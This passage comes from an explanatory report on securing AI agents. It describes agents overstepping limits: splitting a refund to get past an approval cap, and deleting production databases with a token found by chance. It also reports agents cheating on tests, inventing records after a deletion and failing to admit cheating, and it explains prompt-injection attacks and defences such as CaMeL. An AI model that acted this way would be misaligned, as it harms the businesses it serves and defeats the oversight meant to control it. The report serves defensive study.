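|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The share is low because toxic messages are rare, not because the filter is poor. There are 999 harmless messages for every toxic one, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces more false flags than there are toxic messages. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to catch the same 950 toxic messages while flagging fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones.

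How much false flags matter depends on the volume of messages and on what happens to the flagged ones. At the same rates, the shop's 5,000 replies a month would include 5 toxic ones, and the filter would wrongly flag about 50. An employee could read all the flagged replies in under two hours. A service with a billion messages a month would have about 10 million false flags, too many for employees to review, so it would have to block most flagged messages automatically or let them through.

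A filter's published precision, the share of its flags that are correct, can be very misleading. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 99% precision for its guard on a standard test, where it caught 96.7% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of safe ones. These three figures are consistent only if the test contained between nine and ten unsafe prompts for every safe one. If only 1,000 messages in a million were toxic, the same error rates would produce about 90,400 false flags and a precision of about 1%. The rate of false flags should be lower in real traffic, because the safe prompts in this test imitate unsafe ones, but the 99% precision still can't be assumed to hold for a shop's inbox.

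### How well current guard models work

Excessive refusal means that a model or filter rejects harmless requests. A common cause is alarming words in an innocent sentence. Customers of a shop that sells knives and meat cleavers, for example, will often write such sentences.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of guards. It tested eleven existing guards in 13 language settings, using questions based on safety rules from 17 regulatory documents. Some questions broke a rule openly, and others hid the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The guards also judged borderline model responses.

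| Guard model | Open violations caught | Matching safe questions flagged | Disguised violations caught | Unsafe responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 44% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 4% | 16% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

These results understate the guards' abilities. Many of the rules concern duties of AI developers, which most guards were not built to check, and only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each question. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test developed from *RealToxicityPrompts*, PolyGuard-Qwen scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed violations and wrong flags. So a guard can be excellent at recognising familiar abuse but nearly useless on a deployer's own rules. A shop that wants to block comments on nationality should choose a guard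 that accepts written rules and test it on such comments.

False-alarm rates also vary a lot between guards. In *Exstill* (2026), Polyglot-DC2-Guard had a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, against 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard. The researchers developed Polyglot-DC2-Guard themselves, and developers' comparisons tend to favour their own work.

A reported rate of zero deserves particular suspicion. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its model refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, and complied with 41% of the unsafe ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, but the published percentages match a count of one safe prompt and 449 unsafe ones. If the researchers counted this way, the zero comes from a single prompt, and they probably scored many refusals of safe prompts as correct.

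Guards also require more computing, since another model has to read the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company reduced this. Its first system, built to block help with weapons, increased computing by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In the new system, a first check that needs very little computing reads the main model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the first check doesn't refuse anything itself. The extra computing fell to about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use.

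If a toxicity filter could match that 0.05% and still catch 95%, the million messages would produce about 500 false flags instead of 9,990, and two thirds of all flags would be correct. Abuse is harder to define than weapons chemistry, so a toxicity filter may find it harder to reach that rate. The shop can't read the internal activity of a model it rents, but it can copy the two-stage design by running a small classifier on every reply and a larger one on the replies the first one flags.

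### Languages and dialects

A filter's error rate can be much higher for some customers than its average. Ghimire tested a widely used toxicity classifier and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English. For "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8.

The bias comes partly from the people who label the training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language more leniently and African American English more harshly. A classifier may also treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of abuse if the word appears mostly in abusive training examples. One scoring service rated a significant number of drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

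In languages other than English, guards can both flag harmless text and miss harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes guards that learn to raise the score for a non-Latin script alone, so they flag harmless messages in Arabic or Hindi more often. Guards may also miss more in languages with little training text. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo, though at 6% it barely worked in English either.

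With this bias, some of the shop's customers would wait longer for refunds because of how they write, and the overall false-alarm rate wouldn't show it. The shop should measure the rate separately for each language it serves, and for dialects if it can find enough examples.

### Who decides what to block

X and xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The regulator rejected this because the companies built the tool, hosted it and made money from it. Its view seems right for the images because, although users typed the requests, only the companies could have stopped three million of them.

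Musk objects more broadly that the UK wants to suppress free speech (PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*, 2026). Ofcom says it isn't a censor. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it leaves platforms to judge whether a particular post is illegal and examines only whether they took appropriate steps to protect people. Ofcom's answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because a platform that fears a penalty may still block more than the law requires. But the free-speech case is weakest for sexual images of children and stronger for insults or political claims, where people disagree about what is harmful.

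When companies make the decision, they can write private rules that protect their owners as easily as their users. In February 2025, an xAI engineer instructed Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation, and X users again noticed. This risk is a good argument for publishing system instructions, even though publication didn't prevent the July failure.

National rules also differ, so a single worldwide setting will be too strict in some countries and too loose in others. Zhao and colleagues favour guards that take local rules as input. This makes the disagreement easier to manage, but someone still has to choose the rules.

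The refund agent is an easier case than a social network. The kitchen shop can be strict about what its agent writes, because no customer is entitled to abusive replies and anyone who wants to discuss politics can do so elsewhere. It should be far more lenient about what customers write, because a customer who has burnt her hand on a broken kettle may swear while asking for the £38 she is owed.

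## How agents take harmful actions

A reply can be polite, accurate and free of private data while the agent does damage with another of its tools.

Suppose the shop's manager adds "Resolve every complaint the same day" to the system instructions. On Saturday evening a customer writes that her £240 mixer arrived broken. She is entitled to a full refund, but staff must approve any refund above £100. The agent requests £240, and the code returns a message that the request is in a queue. The agent then requests three refunds of £80, and the code pays all three because each is under the limit. On Monday an employee finds the £240 request, sees that the fault is genuine and approves it, which brings the total refunded to £480.

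The agent caused this harm without any attack on the shop. The manager set a deadline without ruling out any way of meeting it, and the limit was an obstacle to meeting it. The agent acted as if the queued request would never go through, when in fact it would. Its refund tool allowed several payments on one order, although the task needed only one. The shop couldn't simply take the money back once it had left.

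An ordinary program usually stops when it meets an obstacle. An agent's loop continues after a refusal, and because developers train models to finish tasks, the next output is often another attempt. This persistence helps when the agent has mistyped an order number, but it can also lead the agent to bypass a limit that somebody set on purpose.

An agent can exceed a narrow request. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the data security company Cyera, describes a user who told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one cryptocurrency position. By the user's account, the agent wrote code that moved nearly the whole available balance, about 1,446 USDT (a token pegged to the dollar), into another trading account. Agents do sometimes stop and ask, and strict instructions make them break rules less often, so Halamish and Tokarev go too far when they argue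 that an agent "has the goal and nothing else", whereas a human engineer automatically considers whether an action is reversible and who else relies on the system.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to 24 April. The company's founder described the deletion the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

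1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where PocketOS tests changes before they reach the live system, called production. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed a token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
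4. The agent used the token to send a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control its service. The token allowed every operation, and the API asked for no confirmation.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the backups in it. This took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

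When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane treats this as a confession, but a model's explanation of its own actions can be false. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on both.

The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive git commands (ones that change the stored history of a program's code) unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, but a careful employee would have understood that the rule's purpose applied.

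Railway published its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). It differs from Crane's first post on several points.

| Question | Crane, the day after | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a narrower token? | No, every token had full access | Yes, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Why did the deletion take effect at once? | The API had no safeguards | The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but this older part of the API did not |
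| What happened to the backups? | They went with the volume | They looked unavailable, but Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite |
| Did PocketOS lose data? | Three months of it | No, Railway recovered all of it |

The last difference arises because Crane wrote before the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane's later statement that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. The disagreement about tokens matters less than it seems, because on either account PocketOS stored a token without knowing that it could delete the company's production data.

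Several secondary accounts get details wrong. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but they are separate companies. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the credential as an Amazon cloud key, which contradicts Crane and Railway. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained in the recovered data, and Halamish and Tokarev also describe a permanent loss. Railway's account of the recovery is more credible because Crane, who had reason to complain, confirmed it.

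The Deep Dive also notes that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement. The published evidence about the agent's instructions therefore comes from Crane alone.

### What the Replit deletion had in common

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026), a blog post promoting a product launch, describes a similar case from July 2025. An agent deleted a live database in a production environment that the user had told it not to touch, then generated fake records. The post doesn't name the company, but the details match a widely reported deletion at Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests.

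The agent may have filled the empty database with invented rows to hide the deletion, as Cyera says, or just to get the application running again. Either explanation would fit much the same traces.

In both cases the agent had access to production, and the prohibition was a sentence in the model's context. Nothing delayed the deletion once the agent requested it. Replit's user had named production explicitly, so a more precise rule would probably not have been enough to protect PocketOS. Crane reaches the same conclusion and calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

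Software that is supposed to enforce a restriction can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed the failure to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

### How small error rates add up

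One wrong step was enough to cause harm at PocketOS, and an agent on a long task takes many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
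| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 98% |

The refund agent runs the model about five times per email. If each run is right 99% of the time, the agent would make at least one mistake in about 5% of emails, or roughly 245 of the shop's 5,000 a month. For a 50-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.98% reliable, or about one error in 5,000 steps.

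Real agents can do better than this because they detect some of their mistakes. If a lookup returns no order, the agent can reread the email and try another number. If it catches and repairs four out of five errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises to about 90%. But to correct a mistake, the agent needs some sign of it and a way to reverse it. If a deletion takes effect immediately, the agent can't undo it, however quickly it detects the mistake. Abdelwahab also warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it, though he gives no data on how often this happens.

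Errors are also rarely independent. Clustered errors can make a failed run worse, though they don't by themselves make a flawless run less likely. If the steps of a 50-step task either all succeed or all fail, and each is 99% reliable, the task succeeds 99% of the time, but in the other 1% every step is wrong. If the shop's agent made independent mistakes on 1% of refunds, staff would find a few scattered errors each week. But if it misread a new returns policy, every refund under that policy would be wrong until somebody noticed. Running the agent again would probably repeat the mistake, and a second copy of the same model might well approve it.

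Agents that see each other's work can also pass on bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

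The shop could create this problem by letting its agent search past cases for examples. The split mixer refund would be on file as a complaint resolved the same day.

### How often agents break limits in tests

Several groups measured such behaviour in the second half of 2026. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

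Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). AISI looked for out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions in its cybersecurity tests (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models hacking challenges, with and without instructions not to cheat.

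| Test | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, cheating on ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Anthropic, use of items from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5.2 3.1%, Opus 5.5 3.3% | Mythos 5 39% |
| AISI, attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests | Mythos Preview 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% |
| Kouremetis, average across models | 8.5% with the harshest warning | 33.0% with no warning |

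The choice of model and version matters, since Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. Small differences between scores are much less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Kouremetis's results are the most useful for anyone who plans to rely on written rules. The harshest prompt listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating by about three quarters, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this may be chance. The study's 1,518 runs amount to only 23 per model for each type of prompt, so one run changes a model's rate by about four percentage points.

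Researchers can also miss cheating. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspection or a model acting as judge, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds shortcuts into the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes them. Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable, since AISI found that models often failed to admit it afterwards.

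### What the tests mean for ordinary business use

A deployer can't estimate how often its agent will cheat by multiplying these rates by its number of tasks. At 0.8%, the refund agent would cheat on 40 of its 5,000 emails a month, but most refund emails contain no tempting shortcut, and the agent has no scorer to tamper with. The tests deliberately include a shortcut, which should make the rates higher than in routine work, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Nobody has measured how far these two effects offset each other for an agent that handles refunds.

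The tests show that current agents sometimes take a prohibited route when one is available. The CERT-In disclosure confirmed that agents have also gone beyond their tasks on live systems, but it did not include a rate. The shop could measure its own agent's rate by giving a test copy 200 cases like that of the broken mixer, in which the honest course is to wait, and counting how often it splits the refund.

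In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). This is a share of companies, not of tasks, so it could be high even if such behaviour were rare. If agents exceeded their scope in one task out of 1,000, a company that had given them 1,000 tasks would have a 63% chance of at least one case (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

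### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev produced the most detailed count of real damage. They started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, press reports and online communities. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an attacker.

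Cyera sells products meant to prevent such harm, which is a reason to check the count carefully. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 rather than the reported total of 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the report doesn't explain the difference. Its text also lists 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while its chart shows 69 and 10.

Some incidents may appear more than once. Three supposedly separate cases of agents stuck in a loop each ended in a $47,000 bill. These seem more likely to be one story retold with different details than a coincidence.

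Not every example involves an agent's action. Halamish and Tokarev include a Sears chatbot whose customer records were in a publicly accessible database because of a configuration error. Several other cases, including the cryptocurrency transfer, rest on one user's complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults.

The underlying records also vary in quality. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a summary labelled as AI-generated that reports significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. If Cyera's model then sorted records like this one, an error in the summary could easily have affected the count.

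Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the wider permissions that companies gave coding agents. That explanation is plausible, but the number of users also grew, and people may have become more likely to report failures once such stories were popular. Nobody can tell whether the average task became riskier without knowing how many tasks agents performed.

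*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A model labelled the reports, which Reward Hacking in the Wild describes as unverified. About 79% caused negligible or minor harm and 3.4% were severe. Destructive actions made up 17.2%, whereas deletions were about a third of Cyera's 188 cases. Cyera chose cases that harmed companies' live systems, so they were bound to look more severe.

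Cyera's most credible finding is that coding agents with broad access and no confirmation step often delete things nobody asked them to delete. This finding would hold even if many cases were miscounted. It is of limited use to the kitchen shop, whose agent has no tool for deleting anything. The most relevant category for the shop is financial harm, for which Cyera's text gives almost twice as many cases as its chart.

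## Limiting what an agent can reach

The shop refunded £480 for a £240 mixer partly because its code compared each payment with the £100 limit separately. If the code had added up the refunds on the order, it would have paid the first £80 and held the second, which would have brought the total to £160. A further rule capping total refunds at the order's price would have prevented the double payment even after an employee approved the £240 request.

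These rules reduce the damage a model's mistakes can do, though they don't make the model more reliable. They apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its current task.

### Why the limit belongs in code

The shop could instead add "never refund more than £100 on one order" to the system instructions. The model would usually comply, but nothing would enforce the limit. The manager's instruction to resolve complaints the same day works against it, and an email containing a fake staff note might too. Written warnings reduced cheating in Kouremetis's tests but didn't end it.

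The code that checks a refund receives only an order number and an amount. It adds any earlier refunds and compares the total with the limit. Because it never reads the email, no wording in the context can change the result. A programmer can also test it directly with £100, £100.01, a negative amount, and two requests that arrive at the same moment.

The limit works only if the agent can't bypass the code that enforces it. The PocketOS agent used a token it happened to find, so the shop should keep its payment credentials where no tool can read them. It could also ask the payment company to cap refunds, in case the shop's code has a bug. The limit would still allow a £38 refund whether or not the customer deserved it.

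### From read-only access to separate systems

The simplest limit is read-only access. The shop gives the agent a database login that can read orders but not change them, and an employee issues the refunds. This prevents the agent from making double payments, but not from exposing data. It may still include another customer's order in its answer, and a tool that fetches web pages can send data out in the address it requests.

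If the agent has to act, the shop can list the tools it may use and have the code reject everything else. Narrow tools are safer than general ones. A tool that refunds an order can do much less damage than one that sends payments to anyone, and a list that includes a tool for running any database command restricts almost nothing. The list can also vary with the email. For a question about opening hours, the agent needs only the policy search.

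Limits on a tool's arguments, or input values, are stricter still. The refund tool could accept only orders that belong to the sender and amounts up to the price paid, minus any earlier refund. The code can always return the money to the original card, so the tool doesn't need an argument for the destination, and an attacker can't change the destination through the model. The code can also give each refund a fixed reference number, so that the payment company rejects a duplicate request sent after a slow response.

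A limit on the refund for each order doesn't cap the total. A thousand emails that each obtained £100 would cost the shop £100,000. If the shop normally refunds about £1,400 a day and caps the agent at £2,500 a day, the agent can pay out at most £5,000 over an unmonitored weekend, however many emails arrive.

Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. When an email arrives, the code can obtain a credential that works for one order and expires after ten minutes. The code attaches the credential to the tool request, so it never enters the model's context. In the largest breach that Dragos found, the thieves tried some stolen keys within hours, by which time a ten-minute key would have expired.

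A sandbox gives the agent its own files and a restricted network connection. It matters most for agents that write and run code, because nobody can list in advance everything a program might do. The sandbox should contain only the credentials the task needs and allow connections only to a few approved network addresses. The refund agent runs no code of its own, but the shop could still limit its server's connections to the model provider, the order database, the payment company and the email service.

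The strongest limit is complete separation between test and live systems. The two need different accounts, credentials and storage, because different names alone give no protection. If no credential within the PocketOS agent's reach had worked on live storage, its wrong guess would have been harmless. The shop's test copy can use invented customers and a payment service that moves no money, but separation does not restrict the copy that handles real refunds.

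### Giving the agent its own identity

Suppose the shop let the refund agent log in as Emma, who manages customer service. The payment log shows that Emma issued three £80 refunds on Saturday evening, but nobody can tell from it whether she or the agent issued them. The agent also has all of Emma's other access, perhaps including staff records, and the shop can't lock the agent out without locking her out too.

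In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe such account sharing as common and argue that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, warns that a compromised agent could approve payments while its audit log entries look legitimate. Shared accounts make that problem worse because investigators may first question the wrong person.

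An agent with its own identity still acts for someone else, so the shop also has to record who delegated what. In OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for this, an authorization server keeps track of permissions and issues the agent a token that other systems can check. The token might state that the refund agent, acting for the customer service team, may refund up to £38 on order 20417 until 18:40. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows this level of detail, whereas older tokens often carry only a broad permission such as "refunds". Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is designed to carry the details along when one agent passes work to another, so that authority shrinks at each step.

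To withdraw an agent's authority, staff cancel its permission and the server stops issuing it tokens. A token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, because many services check only its signature and expiry time. If tokens last ten minutes, the delay is at most ten minutes.

Most tokens work for anyone who copies them. The DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) standard ties a token to a secret key that the legitimate program holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

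OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let its holder into a system without establishing what the holder is allowed to do there. The refund agent can prove its identity and still look up another customer's order, unless the order system also checks which customer the request is for.

### What NIST and OWASP propose

NIST doesn't yet have a standard for agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing standards to agents. The project would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions and track the origin of their data. Besides OAuth, the candidate standards include SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which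 creates and removes accounts across many systems.

Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This is hard for a coding agent but much easier for the refund agent, which needs the same few tools for almost every email. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave out those from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's shopping agent that writes to the shop.

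The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still accepting more. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The finished guide may take a long time, but deployers can already use OAuth and the other main building blocks.

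OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, which are fixed points where an agent platform lets outside code intervene, and a common way to enforce safety policies through them. The launch announcement, Business Wire's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, lists some of these points: when an agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. At each one, a policy check returns allow, deny or modify before the action goes ahead. The shop could write its rule about total refunds once and keep it after moving to another platform.

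The standard is young, and support for it may be uneven. Pillar Security, a company that contributes to it, says a simple deployment can implement a small mandatory core and skip optional layers such as tracking where data came from. The roadmap in *Agent Control Standard*, a possibly outdated copy of the project's code repository, schedules a working agent with deny and modify support for the third version after the preview. Buyers should therefore check that a product can block a refund and not just record it. They should also ask which ACS a vendor means, because Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification with a similar purpose.

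### The Rule of Two

Limits on each tool don't show whether a combination of tools is safe. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for that, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
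- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, either through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Willison's third condition is a way to send data out. Meta's third condition is broader, so it also covers an agent that can issue refunds but can't send messages.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Its designers could remove A by letting it read only emails from trusted senders, remove B by running it without real private data, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent may also change its combination partway through a session. It could research a topic on the open web, then have outside communication permanently switched off before it reads internal files.

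The refund agent has all three properties. It needs A and B to do its job, so the shop can restrict only C, by fixing the destinations for replies and refunds in advance.

The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but it treats each property as present or absent, so reading one customer's order and reading the whole database both count as B. The rule also addresses only prompt injection. By Crane's account, no attacker was involved at PocketOS. If the coding agent read only the company's own files, it had B and C without A, so the rule would have permitted the agent that deleted the database. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

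### Six designs that contain untrusted text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

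| Design | How it works | Example at the shop | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | "Where is my parcel?" makes the code send a tracking link | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | An employee asks for a summary of today's complaints, and the plan is to read them and email the manager | Change the text of the summary |
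| Map-reduce | A separate model run handles each document and returns a restricted value | Each of 300 complaints gets one of six labels | Get the wrong label for itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The second model finds the order number, and the first passes it on without seeing it | Supply a false order number |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The program looks up an order, checks the complaint and drafts a reply | Change values that the program handles |
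| Context minimisation | The code removes the user's message once it has produced a request | The model that writes the reply sees the decision but not the email | Influence the request, but not the wording of the reply |

One case study is a customer service chatbot for a furniture retailer, which can file returns and cancel orders. A classifier that rejects questions unrelated to furniture is a weak defence, because an attacker can put a sofa question and a hostile request in the same message. An action selector is stricter, because it compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs only the closest match. However, it also rejects legitimate requests that are not on the list.

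The main threat to both the furniture shop and the refund agent is the customer's own message, which limits the value of several designs. Plan-then-execute, for example, assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. If the refund agent planned its steps from the customer's email, an attacker could use the email to dictate those steps.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The dual LLM design stops untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions, but the text can still change the values those actions use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL to close this gap, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a shop employee types, "Refund order 20417 if the customer's email reports a fault."

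1. A privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python that looks up the order, fetches the email, checks it for a reported fault and, if there is one, refunds the price.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns yes or no. Hidden instructions can make this answer wrong, but they can't add a step to the program.
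4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values keeps their labels, so text from the email stays marked as untrusted however often the program copies or rewrites it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

A policy might forbid any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. The £38 comes from the order record, so the refund goes through. If the email contains a demand for £100 as a goodwill gesture and that figure reaches the refund call, the interpreter blocks the payment because the figure is labelled as untrusted.

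The customer can still lie about the lid and get £38. But she could tell the same lie to a human employee, so prompt injection gains her nothing extra.

The labels also cover a case that a sandbox misses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that when a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check whether the recipient is entitled to read each value in the email.

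CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a map of all its possible paths and tests the map against rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at every step or happen eventually. The payment policy looks like this:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

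AG means "at every step on every path", and "tainted" means that a value comes from an untrusted source. Other rules can require an event to happen, which a check on single calls can't easily enforce. For example, the shop could require that every refund request it puts on hold eventually gets an answer. If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the model can try to repair the program. The map treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

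### What the protection costs

In Debenedetti and colleagues' own tests, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, compared with 84% without protection. Later tests by other researchers found a larger drop.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. Most earlier tests had used fixed attack texts, but in this one another LLM rewrote each attack up to six times and was told only whether the attack had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

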